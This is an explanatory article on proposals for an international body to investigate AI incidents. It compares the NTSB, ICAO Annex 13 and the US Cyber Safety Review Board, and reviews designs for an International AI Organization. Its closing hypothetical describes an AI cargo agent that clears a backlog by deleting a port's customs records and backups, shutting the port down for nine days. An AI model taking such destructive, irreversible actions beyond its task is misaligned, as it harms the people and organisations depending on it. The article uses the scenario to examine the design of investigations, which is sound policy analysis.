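# Proposals for an international body to investigate AI incidents

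## What an accident investigator does

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, or acts outside the limits set for it. Since 2016, researchers, policy groups and legislators have proposed independent bodies to investigate these incidents, much as accident boards investigate air crashes. Some proposals call for a national board and others for an international one. As of December 2026, no international investigator exists.

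The proposed body would carry out safety investigations, which look for the causes of an incident to prevent a repeat and do not assign blame or liability. A safety investigator does not issue fines, write rules or decide who compensates the victims. The usual argument for these limits is that people talk more freely to someone who cannot punish them.

Two models from aviation recur in the proposals: the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation. The NTSB is an agency with about 400 staff, while Annex 13 is a set of rules for governments and has no investigators of its own.

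### The National Transportation Safety Board

Congress created the NTSB in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation. The department also houses the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the aviation rules, certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control. The arrangement was awkward, because honest crash investigators will sometimes criticize the FAA. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 separated the board from the department, effective April 1975. *Fly By*, Featherston and Sterman's investigation of the board's independence, quotes the Act's reasoning that no agency could do this work "unless it is totally separate and independent from any other".

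The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board has five board members. Under *Title 49—Transportation* of the U.S. Code, the President appoints them to five-year terms with the Senate's consent. No more than three may belong to the same political party, and at least three must have recognized technical expertise in a field such as accident reconstruction or human factors. The President may remove a member for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

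The strength of that clause's protection is now in dispute. In March 2026 the White House dismissed Todd Inman, whose term ran to 2029. AIN's *Another NTSB Board Member Prematurely Dismissed* (2026) counted him as the second member removed early under the current administration. Inman said the notice gave no reason. According to Funk's *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a 'political hit job'* (2026), the White House alleged misconduct and Inman called the dismissal a "political hit job". The former vice chair, Alvin Brown, has sued over his own removal. Democracy Forward's *Brown v Trump amended complaint* (2025) argues that Congress allowed removal only on the listed grounds. An AI body that copied the NTSB's charter would also have this clause, which so far has not kept either man in office.

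The board's powers to gather evidence look stronger. Under the U.S. Code, its investigators may enter the property where an accident happened and inspect any related records, including electronic ones. Whoever holds the aircraft must preserve it and may move it only as the board's regulations allow. The board alone decides who tests a part, how they test it and who witnesses the test. It can also issue subpoenas, which are orders to testify or hand over records. If someone ignores one, the board can ask a federal court to enforce it, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt.

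In 2024 Congress gave the board the power to require operators, manufacturers, and manufacturers' suppliers and parent companies to hand over recordings, the information needed to read them, and enough design and performance data for the board to run its own simulations of the accident. The nearest AI equivalent would apply to AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. An investigator would want the transcript, which records what the agent did in one run, and the means to run the same model again under the same conditions.

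An investigator needs people who understand the evidence as well as the power to demand it. The NTSB had 416 employees in September 2025, and its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) put the annual load at more than 1,300 new domestic cases and about 450 foreign ones. To handle this load, it brings outside organisations, including aircraft manufacturers, into its investigations through what it calls the party system. The NTSB's *The Party System* explains that the FAA is a party by law and that the board chooses the others for their technical expertise. People in legal or litigation posts may not take part, and all participants report to the NTSB.

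The parties help to gather facts and check the factual reports for accuracy, but NTSB staff do the analysis and write the final report without them. A party may submit its own proposed findings, which go into the public docket. Nobody from outside the agency may interact with the board members while they deliberate in public.

The objection to this arrangement is that a company whose part may have failed helps to establish what failed. Featherston and Sterman cite a 2000 RAND Corporation study, which found that the system worked well enough in most cases but that the conflict of interest "may jeopardize, or be perceived to jeopardize, the integrity" of an investigation. They also analyzed NTSB records from 2015 to 2023 and found that in an average year the board sent nobody to the scene of at least 21.8% of fatal aviation events. The pandemic year of 2020 raises that average, but the board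 often leaves on-scene work to the FAA or others, and the FAA may itself be at fault. Joe Sedor, an NTSB adviser, answered that the board keeps control throughout: "We do not delegate the investigation."

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) uses company engineers to help establish the facts of an accident but keeps them out of the conclusions. It can do this because it has engineers of its own. An AI investigator would depend more heavily on company staff, because the people who best understand a frontier model mostly work for the company that built it. Without their help, the investigator would be guessing.

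An NTSB inquiry produces a finding of "probable cause". Staff draft the report, and the five board members vote on the cause, the recommendations and any changes to the draft (NTSB, 2024). The U.S. Code bars other agencies, and specifically the Secretary of Transportation, from taking part in the determination of probable cause, even if they took part in the investigation. The finding can leave much unexplained. After a small plane crashed near Buffalo in 2020, the board concluded that the pilot had lost control "for undetermined reasons".

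The board then issues recommendations, but it cannot regulate equipment or operations or start an enforcement action. By September 2025 it had issued 15,682 recommendations to more than 2,500 recipients. When a recommendation goes to the Secretary of Transportation, the law requires the Secretary to reply in writing within 90 days. The Secretary may accept the recommendation in full, accept it in part or refuse it, but must give reasons for a refusal. The board publishes both the recommendation and the reply.

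### Annex 13 and the role of ICAO

A company in one country may design an aircraft that crashes in another, while flying for an airline based in a third. Annex 13 settles who investigates. According to ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, the "State of Occurrence", where the crash happened, must open an investigation and is responsible for running it. It may delegate all or part of the work to another state or to a regional organisation. Four other states may each appoint an accredited representative to take part:

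- the state that registered the aircraft
- the state where the operator is based
- the state with jurisdiction over the designer
- the state with jurisdiction over the company that did the final assembly

A state with a special interest, such as one whose citizens died, may send an expert with lesser rights. That expert can visit the scene, see the facts the lead state releases and receive the final report. The NTSB works on about 450 foreign cases a year under this arrangement, as the accredited representative of the United States.

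IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026) summarises the procedure in the current edition. Every state must have an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulator. For accidents that draw heightened public attention, the authority should publish a preliminary report within 30 days. The lead state sends its draft final report to the other participating states for comment and should append any comments it rejects, so that disagreements are on the record. It should publish the final report within twelve months if possible. If it does not, it must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. If the state where the accident occurred neither investigates nor delegates the investigation, another entitled state may ask in writing to take over, and should go ahead if it receives no reply within 30 days.

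The sole objective is prevention. An Annex 13 investigation does not apportion blame or liability.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency responsible for the annex, does not investigate the crash under this procedure. By its own account, it normally takes no part in the investigation. It joins only when the responsible state asks, usually as an observer or to explain what the annex requires. ICAO's accident investigation section drafts and updates the rules, gives guidance on reporting, and contributes to the programme under which ICAO audits states' safety oversight. Its investigators sometimes advise on procedure in cases of "heightened public attention or diplomatic sensitivity". ICAO has also drafted a template law for states that lack an investigation authority, the *Model Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation Act* (2013).

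The phrase "an ICAO-style investigator for AI" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean an international body that writes common rules and leaves investigations to national boards, an auditor that checks how well those boards work, or a network of national boards based on one model law. Many readers will probably picture an international team that investigates incidents itself, which ICAO does not normally do.

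The rule about the State of Occurrence would also work poorly for AI incidents. A plane crash leaves wreckage in one country, whose government controls access to it. An AI agent might run on servers in one country, under the control of a developer in a second, and damage computer systems in a third. If the country that suffered the harm led the inquiry, most of the evidence would lie outside its jurisdiction. An AI version of Annex 13 would have to give the State of Design a larger role, or oblige it to obtain the records for the other states.

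### The collision near Washington, January 2025

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard died. Because a civil aircraft was involved, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had to investigate, with the military taking part.

Homendy (2026), the board's chairwoman, described the sequence to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. About two minutes before impact, the tower controller told the helicopter crew about a jet circling to land on runway 33. The helicopter's cockpit recorder did not pick up the word "circling" because radio reception was poor. The instructor pilot reported the traffic in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye, and the controller agreed. With less than 20 seconds left,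 the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet, but a 0.8-second press of a microphone key aboard the helicopter blocked the words "pass behind that". The controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes, and he had 12 aircraft on his frequency 90 seconds before the collision.

The board's first 15 findings mostly rule out possible causes: the crews were qualified, there was no sign of fatigue or mechanical failure, the weather was clear, and the tower had enough staff to split the controller's job in two. The board then asked why a missed word could kill 67 people, rather than looking for someone to blame. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) says that the FAA's route let helicopters fly directly beneath an active approach path without adequate safeguards. The FAA had data showing repeated close encounters near the airport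 but had not analysed them sufficiently or acted in time. The Army had no programme for monitoring flight data from its helicopters near major airports. According to AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026), the statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to put the route so close to a runway approach.

On 27 January 2026, two days before the first anniversary of the crash, the members approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations. Thirty-three of the recommendations went to the FAA, eight to the Army, and the other nine to the Department of Transportation, a military aviation policy board and a technical standards body.

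In September 2026 the board rated 11 of the FAA's 33 replies "unacceptable". According to Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*, the board uses this label when an agency disagrees, offers an alternative that would not fix the problem, or takes too long. The FAA had, however, finished reviewing helicopter routes in four cities, was reviewing them in six more, and had issued a directive to keep helicopters and airplanes apart.

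The main dispute is over ADS-B In, a receiver that shows pilots the positions of other aircraft. Aircraft in busy airspace must already broadcast their position, but they are not required to carry the receiver. In the board's simulations, it would have given the jet's crew 59 seconds of warning and the helicopter's crew 48. The FAA did not indicate in its reply whether it would write a rule. Airways' *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations* traces the board's push for cockpit alerts back to at least 2008. The FAA declined to require them in 2019, after a fatal collision in Alaska, and took the same position in 2024.

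So the NTSB can investigate an accident quickly and well and then wait years for someone to act on its recommendations. The recommendations still gave Congress a basis for legislation. The Senate unanimously passed a bill in December 2025, and in April 2026 the House voted 396 to 10 for its own bill to address dozens of the recommendations, after the board had given technical advice on the text. By 17 November the two chambers had agreed to require the receivers on civilian aircraft, according to *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026). They had not yet settled the provisions for military aircraft, such as the Army helicopter in the crash, which had not been broadcasting its position that night.

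This leverage depends on having a regulator to pressure. The FAA can order new equipment, and the NTSB can publicly embarrass it for not doing so. In a country with no AI regulator, an AI board that addressed its recommendations to companies would have little leverage beyond publicity.

### Reporting, investigation, audit and enforcement

Four activities tend to blur together in discussions of AI incidents, and aviation gives them to different people.

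Incident reporting means notifying an authority or recording in a database that something happened, which does not by itself establish the cause. Reports alone may achieve little. In the Washington case, the data already included the near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, yet an outside body worked out what they had in common only after a fatal collision. The laws passed since 2024 that make AI developers report incidents mostly require this kind of notification.

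An accident investigator starts from one event, or a cluster of similar ones, and works back to the causes. An auditor doesn't need an event to start from, and checks whether an organisation or a government has the safeguards it should have, as ICAO does with its member states. Much of the work of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, is closer to auditing, because they usually test before anything has gone wrong.

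Enforcement means punishing a breach of the rules or compelling someone to stop. In US aviation, that is the FAA's job. If the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chair, concludes that an accident may have been an intentional crime, the FBI takes priority, though the NTSB may continue its own inquiry. The NTSB does not bring enforcement cases, but the separation is incomplete because it hears appeals from pilots and others against FAA penalties.

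### Six questions to ask of a proposal

Most proposals for an AI investigator include the word "independent", but they differ considerably in their details. Six questions show how they differ.

1. Which events does it cover? Annex 13 defines an accident by death or serious injury, by damage that needs repair, or by a missing aircraft. The NTSB must investigate every civil aviation accident but chooses among highway crashes. AI has no trigger as clear as a crash, so a proposal has to set a threshold and say whether near misses count.

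2. Who can start an inquiry? The NTSB needs nobody's permission. A body that must wait for a minister's request or a developer's invitation may never see the most embarrassing cases.

3. What evidence can it compel? The test is whether it can demand records, systems and testimony from an unwilling company, and have them preserved in the meantime. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel that reviewed major hacks, had no subpoena power.

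4. Who appoints it, and who pays? The NTSB depends on the President for its members and on Congress for its money, $145 million in the 2027 request apart from the cost of moving its headquarters. The U.S. Code gives it one unusual protection. It must send Congress its budget request at the same time as it sends it to the White House, and no other agency may insist on reviewing the request first.

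5. What does it publish? The NTSB must put its accident reports online free of charge. If one takes more than two years, the board has to explain the delay to two congressional committees and update them every 90 days. Trade secrets get special treatment: the board may release them to the public only to protect health and safety, and only after the owner has had a chance to comment. AI developers would surely ask for at least as much.

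6. Can anyone use its findings in court? The U.S. Code keeps every part of an NTSB report out of civil suits for damages, and it restricts access to cockpit recordings, which a judge may release to a litigant only where a fair trial requires it. In practice the edges are less sharp. According to CSH Law's *What Information From an NTSB Report Is Admissible Evidence in Court*, courts admit the factual portions at most. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a court in Washington State that struck out a report despite the argument that factual information was admissible. The rule leaves victims free to sue, but they have to prove their case with other evidence.

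## Early US proposals and the Cyber Safety Review Board, 2016 to 2025

In November 2016 Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that faulty, biased or malicious algorithms need independent oversight. He repeated the argument in a lecture to the Alan Turing Institute in London on 30 May 2017, where, according to Quartz's *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated like cars*, he called for a "National Algorithm Safety Board" similar to the NTSB.

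In his lecture slides, *Algorithmic Accountability*, Shneiderman (2017) divided oversight into three kinds. Planning oversight happens before a system goes into use. In a Science Friday interview, *Can You Hold An Algorithm Accountable?*, he compared it to a zoning board reviewing the plans for a house, followed by an inspector visiting the finished building and issuing a certificate of occupancy. Continuous monitoring happens while the system is in use, and his example was the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks. Retrospective analysis happens after a failure, and his example was the NTSB.

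Retrospective analysis is now called safety investigation in this field. Approving a design in advance is closer to the FAA's certification of aircraft, and a board that did both would sometimes have to investigate a system it had approved. Congress took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation because of much the same conflict.

Shneiderman's slides also cover how independent the board would be, its subpoena power and its power to enforce recommendations. An algorithm board with both powers would have been stronger than the NTSB, which cannot make anyone follow its recommendations, and closer to a regulator. He treated compensation as a separate problem, and wanted to change the terms in most software contracts that hold the developer harmless if the product fails.

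He was later more open to other institutions doing this work. Maryland Today's *UMD Human-Computer Interaction Expert Says Faulty Machine Learning Algorithms Risk Safety* summarises a 2023 essay in which he asked whether existing regulators, such as the Food and Drug Administration, could take it on. Accounting firms might audit algorithms, and insurers might guide technology companies as they guide builders. Those alternatives would cover approval and monitoring fairly well, but none obviously replaces the team that investigates after a crash.

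### A catalogue without investigators

The AI field copied aviation's catalogue of cases first, probably because a catalogue needs no legislation. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) described the AI Incident Database, a public collection that already held more than 1,000 reports. Its two models were the US aviation accident database and the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which numbers each publicly known software security flaw so that everyone can refer to it consistently. The AI database also numbers each incident and can attach multiple reports to it. Incident 3, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, had 18 reports.

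McGregor expected developers to search the AI Incident Database before they built something. A product manager planning a recommendation system for children would find incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate videos. An engineer working on a self-driving car would find incident 36, in which a woman in China was shamed for jaywalking because an image recognition system mistook her picture on the side of a bus for her. The engineer could then add pictures on vehicles to the safety tests.

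Aviation records, however, include the findings of experts who have examined the flight data. The AI Incident Database instead collects articles from the popular, trade and academic press, whose writers usually have no access to a developer's internal records. If the articles disagree about the cause of an incident, the database keeps them all. McGregor acknowledged that the number of articles mostly measures how much attention an incident attracted.

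McGregor deliberately avoided central analysis. The project belonged to the Partnership on AI, which technology companies fund and whose directors come from those companies and from non-profits. Its members had once considered endorsing a Google competition to reduce bias in image recognition, but dropped the idea because they could not agree whether anyone should improve computer vision of people at all. McGregor even left the incidents untitled, partly because he thought the members would struggle to agree on titles. Agreeing on the causes of incidents was unlikely to be easier.

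In 2021 Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published *AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat*. It recommended that the US government work with private companies to help share information about AI accidents and near misses. It also recommended that the government fund safety research, invest in standards and testing, and work with other countries to reduce the risk of accidents. Companies could have shared cases that journalists never found, but someone would still have had to investigate them.

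### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US Cyber Safety Review Board has been the closest thing to an accident board for software. The Atlantic Council (2024) traces it to SolarWinds, an espionage campaign discovered in December 2020, in which hackers hid malicious code in updates to a widely used network management product. President Biden responded in May 2021 by ordering the Secretary of Homeland Security to set up the board (Executive Order 14028).

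The order (Federal Register, 2021) gave the board SolarWinds as its first case and 90 days to produce recommendations. After that, the board would meet when the government formed a special coordination group in response to a serious incident, or when the President or the Secretary asked for a review. The order gave members no power to open a case on their own.

The order required the board to include representatives of the Department of Defense, the Department of Justice, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency for cybersecurity. Other members would come from private security or software suppliers. One of the chair and deputy chair had to come from government and the other from industry. ExecutiveGov reported that the director of CISA would appoint up to 20 members. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)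 Members* lists 15, including a Google vice president as deputy chair and a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike.

The board had no subpoena power. DHS's *Notice of the Establishment of the Cyber Safety Review Board* describes the board's role as advisory only, and under the order, its members were to suggest how to get the affected people and companies to cooperate. The Secretary would decide every two years whether to renew the board.

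The board started work in February 2022 but never carried out the SolarWinds review, even though the president had directly ordered it. ProPublica reported that experts could not explain why. Its journalists had found that Microsoft knew for years about a flaw that the hackers exploited and had refused to fix it, so a full public account would have badly damaged the company. These findings don't show that anyone protected Microsoft.

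The first report instead examined a flaw in Log4j, free software built into products around the world. The second, in August 2023, covered Lapsus$, a hacking group that extorted companies and government agencies. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *2023 Year in Review* (2024), the group often used its access to one victim to break into others.

Witnesses at a January 2024 hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs supported the idea of the board but criticized these two reports (*The Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024). Tarah Wheeler, who runs a security company, told the senators that the reports' advice amounted to installing updates and using better login checks, which everyone in her field already knew. She suggested that if such a board had investigated the 1935 airliner crash that killed a senator, it might have reported that the pilot flew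 into the ground and advised pilots not to do it again.

John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents 80 large technology companies, said its members considered Log4j an obvious choice for the board to review. But they questioned the decision to study a group of hackers and felt that the second report mostly repeated other people's recommendations. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council also wanted the board to stick to specific incidents, because it could then look for root causes that nobody else was investigating.

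The Lapsus$ report had at least one practical use. The Federal Communications Commission cited it in an advisory to mobile phone companies about SIM swapping, a fraud in which a criminal gets a victim's phone number transferred to a device the criminal controls.

### The Microsoft inquiry

The third investigation was much more thorough. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary and the ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Secretary of Homeland Security announced the review that August, and the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* is dated 20 March 2024.

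An online mail service lets a user in by issuing a token, a digital pass that it signs with a secret key. The hackers had obtained a Microsoft signing key from 2016 and were forging tokens with it. Microsoft had meant to retire that key in March 2021, but it was still replacing keys of this type by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether that year after the process contributed to a large cloud outage. It had no system to warn staff that an old key was still active.

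The stolen key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens let the hackers into government and business accounts too. With the key and the flaw, they could open almost any mailbox on the service. The State Department noticed the intrusion, which Microsoft had missed, because it had paid for a premium service that logged access to its mailboxes and had written its own alert, "Big Yellow Taxi", to search the log for unusual activity.

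The board never learned how the hackers got the key, because Microsoft did not know. The company drew up 46 hypotheses and was still working on them nine months later. In September 2023 it published a blog post saying the key had most probably leaked through a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. Microsoft soon realised it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key and admitted this to the board in November, but it left the post unchanged. At one point it told the board that the errors were "not material". It corrected the post on 12 March 2024, after repeated written questions from the board and eight days before the date on the report.

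The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It reached this conclusion partly by comparing Microsoft with other large cloud companies, which had safeguards that Microsoft lacked. At least one major provider already used each of the technical measures the board recommended for keys and tokens, so Microsoft could not easily call them impractical.

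The report contains 25 recommendations. The board asked Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a reform plan with deadlines, and asked the company's managers to consider delaying new features until security had improved. As an advisory body, the board could not enforce its recommendations, but it proposed that CISA check every year which safeguards the cloud companies had adopted and publish the results, including the name of any company that refused to answer.

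Microsoft changed after the report, although it is hard to say how much of the change was due to the board. SecurityWeek credited the report with triggering major changes at the company. In May 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, sent staff a memo telling them to put security above all else. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024), one of the members who conducted the review, describes significant work on old technology and basic security, and points to the Secure Future Initiative, Microsoft's programme of security reforms.

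But Microsoft announced that programme in November 2023, four months before the board finished. By the time of the report, Microsoft had also changed its security leadership and stopped charging extra for some detailed logs. The inquiry may have sped up these changes, since Microsoft knew from August that it was coming. Customers finally learned that Microsoft did not know how it had lost the key, which is a smaller effect but the clearest one of the board's own work.

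### Evidence by consent

The board relied on companies' willingness to talk for everything it learned from them. Its chair and deputy chair thanked Microsoft for "full cooperation" and wrote that they believed the company had answered every question as well as it could. They saw the three reviews as a record of growing cooperation with industry, researchers and foreign governments. The best defence of the voluntary model is that Microsoft, while under heavy criticism, gave the board briefings and documents for months and admitted that one of its public statements was wrong, even though it could expect a harsh report.

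A subpoena would not have filled the main gap, because Microsoft had no logs showing how the key was stolen. The board recommended that cloud companies record all access to such keys and keep the records for at least two years after a key expires. An AI investigator would face the same difficulty with transcripts, because the power to demand them is little use unless developers are already required to keep them.

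Still, Microsoft had strong reasons to cooperate. The US government was both its customer and one of the victims, and a refusal would have been very public. A company with less to lose might have declined, and the board could not have forced it to cooperate. The board also could not be sure that it had seen everything that mattered. Wheeler, who has worked on responses to major incidents, told the senators that a lawyer had once told her to "shut up" while she was trying to stop a leak. She said that, in her experience, the real answers were "about three layers deeper" than what she understood the board to be getting.

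The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had asked Congress to give the board subpoena power. Miller raised three objections at the hearing. CISA was still writing the rules for a new law on reporting cyber incidents, so nobody yet knew what information companies would have to hand over even without a subpoena. CISA also relied on companies to share information willingly, and subpoenas would make that relationship more adversarial. Finally, board members from one company might issue demands to a competitor.

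Herr answered that subpoenas are a normal tool of investigation and that these would come from a body that could not punish anyone. He compared incident reports to the tabs on a folder, whose contents an investigator needs to see. Wheeler agreed with Miller that the existing board should not have subpoena power, because a demand from its industry members would look anti-competitive and one from its officials would look like indirect regulation. She wanted Congress to create an independent agency with full-time investigators and give it that power instead.

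Miller and Wheeler were closer than they sounded, because two of Miller's objections concerned who would hold the power, and Wheeler's agency would have addressed much of both. Miller's members also made it a condition that Congress exempt whatever they gave the board from freedom of information requests and keep it out of lawsuits and enforcement proceedings. An AI developer would probably want the same protections.

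### Members with other jobs

The board had rules on conflicts of interest. Its chair, Robert Silvers, told Lawfare that private-sector members served in a personal capacity and could not pass information to their employers. They had to declare their assets and sources of income, and ethics lawyers checked each member at the start of a review. Heather Adkins, the deputy chair from Google, withdrew from the Microsoft case because Google competes directly with Microsoft.

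Twelve members took part without her. Google remained a witness, though, and the board relied on Google's own briefing to describe how the company had rebuilt its identity system, which the board presented as good practice. Nothing suggests that the description is wrong, but Google had an interest in looking better than Microsoft, and a part-time board had limited means of checking Google's account.

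The government members also had conflicts of interest, which attracted less attention. Eight of the twelve members were federal officials. CISA, the FBI and the NSA all gave evidence and had representatives on the panel, although the board's job under the executive order included assessing how agencies had responded. The report criticizes Microsoft much more than the government. The evidence may well justify that, but readers have to rely partly on the board's judgment.

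Wheeler asked the senators to imagine the same arrangement in aviation, with the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and Delta's chief revenue officer investigating a crash. Herr answered this criticism by saying that a board without any potential conflicts would be too far removed from the technology to do useful work. He suggested a core of full-time members, with substitutes of similar expertise for anyone who had to withdraw. Some of Miller's members valued security companies' knowledge of attacks around the world, while others feared that a handful of competitors would gain an advantage.

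Herr's compromise seems the most practical of these. It resembles the NTSB's party system, which keeps company engineers from helping write the conclusions, whereas the Cyber Safety Review Board let its industry experts do so.

### Dismissal during the Salt Typhoon review

Late in 2024 the board began investigating Salt Typhoon, a group backed by the Chinese government that had hacked nine US telecommunications companies, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The hackers had also targeted the communications of people close to Donald Trump and JD Vance, so the incoming administration had its own reasons to want the board's findings.

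On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, Benjamine Huffman, ended all current memberships of the department's advisory committees with immediate effect. Defense One's *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against ‘misuse of resources’* (2025) quotes his memo, which gave eliminating "misuse of resources" as a reason and said outgoing members were welcome to reapply. Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025) reported that only the Cyber Safety Review Board's members from outside government had gone, while TechTarget's *Cyber Safety Review Board axed in DHS cost-cutting move* reported that all memberships had ended. Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) noted that the same order emptied the department's AI Safety and Security Board.

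Mark Green, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, defended the decision. He argued that the previous director of CISA had chosen the members, and that the new leadership should be free to appoint others, change the board's structure or decide that another kind of body would work better. Brian Harrell, a DHS official in Trump's first term, said such changes were common with any new administration. *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a blog post by someone who had served on or worked with two of the department's other committees, contradicts him, calling the dismissals purely political and predicting that the new committees would tell the department what it wanted to hear.

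The 2021 order did not protect the board's members. It set no grounds for removing them and let the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department housed the board, decide whether to renew it. DHS had sent Congress a draft bill to establish the board in law, and the Atlantic Council had published detailed advice on what such a law should contain, including public criteria for choosing cases. Congress had not passed such a law when Huffman signed his memo. Bills introduced in 2026 would create a successor by statute.

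A statute would have made the dismissals harder, though the early removals at the NTSB suggest it might not have prevented them. The larger difference between the two boards was their staff. The NTSB's own investigators could continue their cases after it lost those members, but the Cyber Safety Review Board relied on its members to do much of the investigating, so the memo dismissing them put the Salt Typhoon inquiry in doubt.

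## Designs for an international AI organisation, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within half a year people were proposing global agencies for AI. In spring 2023, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to oversee efforts to build superintelligence. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon backed the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

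The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities, verifies that states comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and reports violations to the UN Security Council (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). Brundage describes what an AI version might do in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*. Its inspectors would know where the biggest data centres are and make sure that no chips had gone missing and that nobody was carrying out a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on a thumb drive. They would also audit the AI systems trained or used there against safety and security standards.

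Such inspectors would have some of the access an accident investigator needs, but they would be looking for broken rules. If a company followed every rule and still had an accident, they would have no violation to report.

An older proposal, the International Artificial Intelligence Agency put forward by the legal scholar Chesterman (2021), came a little closer to investigation. According to Cosmos' *Redlining the robots*, countries such as the United States and China would share some of their technology, and in return states would promise not to build lethal autonomous weapons. The agency would also develop a forensic capability to identify those responsible for "rogue" AI, gather information about such systems and give early notice of emergencies, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 literature review by Maas and Villalobos. But such forensic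 work resembles a police inquiry more than a safety investigation.

### The International AI Organization

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO). The design takes aviation as one model and also borrows from the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering. The IAIO would certify states, and each state would regulate the companies on its territory.

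*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, describes a process that would start with a group of states agreeing on minimum standards for civilian AI, which excludes systems that governments build for military or intelligence purposes. It suggests that a few major players would be enough to start.

Each state would then write the standards into its own law. Trager and colleagues sketch a version with three kinds of licence: one for each model trained with more than about 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, one for the companies that train such models, and one for data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Before training a model, a company would tell its national regulator what data, methods and hardware it planned to use. The company or a third party would assess the risks, and the regulator could check that the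 training ran on the declared hardware. Data centres would have to turn away unlicensed customers.

The IAIO would then check that the state's law contained the agreed standards and that its regulator could reliably enforce them, much as ICAO audits states' aviation oversight.

Trade restrictions would pressure states to comply. Certified states would ban imports of products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell chips to those states. Aviation has a precedent, as the FAA can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's safety oversight falls short of ICAO standards.

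Trager and colleagues also propose an optional rule that would make the trade ban a condition of certification. Punishing a state that breaks an agreement is normally costly, so each government hopes that another will do it. Under this rule, the punishment would happen by default, and governments would have to act together to avoid it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one large market left, others might follow and the arrangement could break down.

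For states that could not afford a capable regulator, the IAIO would monitor companies on request, but the states themselves would still impose any penalties. In support, Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared his agency's inspections to those of an elevator company. He said that a sign saying the owner of the house had inspected the elevator might not have "the same credibility".

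Blix's point applies at least as well to the states where the leading AI companies are based. The design still expects those states to do their own monitoring, because Trager and colleagues thought technical secrets would probably leak to rival states if international staff scrutinised the most advanced companies.

The proposal for an International AI Organisation (IAIO) left its legal form open. It expressed doubt that the IAIO should be a UN agency, because the five permanent members of the Security Council have more divergent interests in AI than in aviation or nuclear power. The IAIO could instead be an independent non-profit organisation or a partnership between governments and companies, perhaps with board seats reserved for the most advanced AI states. The proposal called for governments to agree on the structure within six months of a summit, citing the 1944 Chicago Convention, which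 52 governments negotiated in about a month.

### A failure inside a certified state

Suppose the IAIO has certified State A, and a company there sells an AI agent for managing cargo, which a port in State B uses. The agent's model is licensed and has passed its risk assessment. The agent tries to clear a backlog of bookings by deleting the port's customs records, then deletes the backups, and the port closes for nine days.

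State A's regulator would probably investigate, because it has the licence file and can demand records from the company and punish it. But it also approved the model, so it would be examining its own decision. The licensing standards that Trager and colleagues sketch do not include a separate investigation authority.

State B suffered the damage, and under Annex 13 it would lead the inquiry. Under the IAIO design, it could complain but would have no right to see the agent's transcript, send a representative or comment on a draft report.

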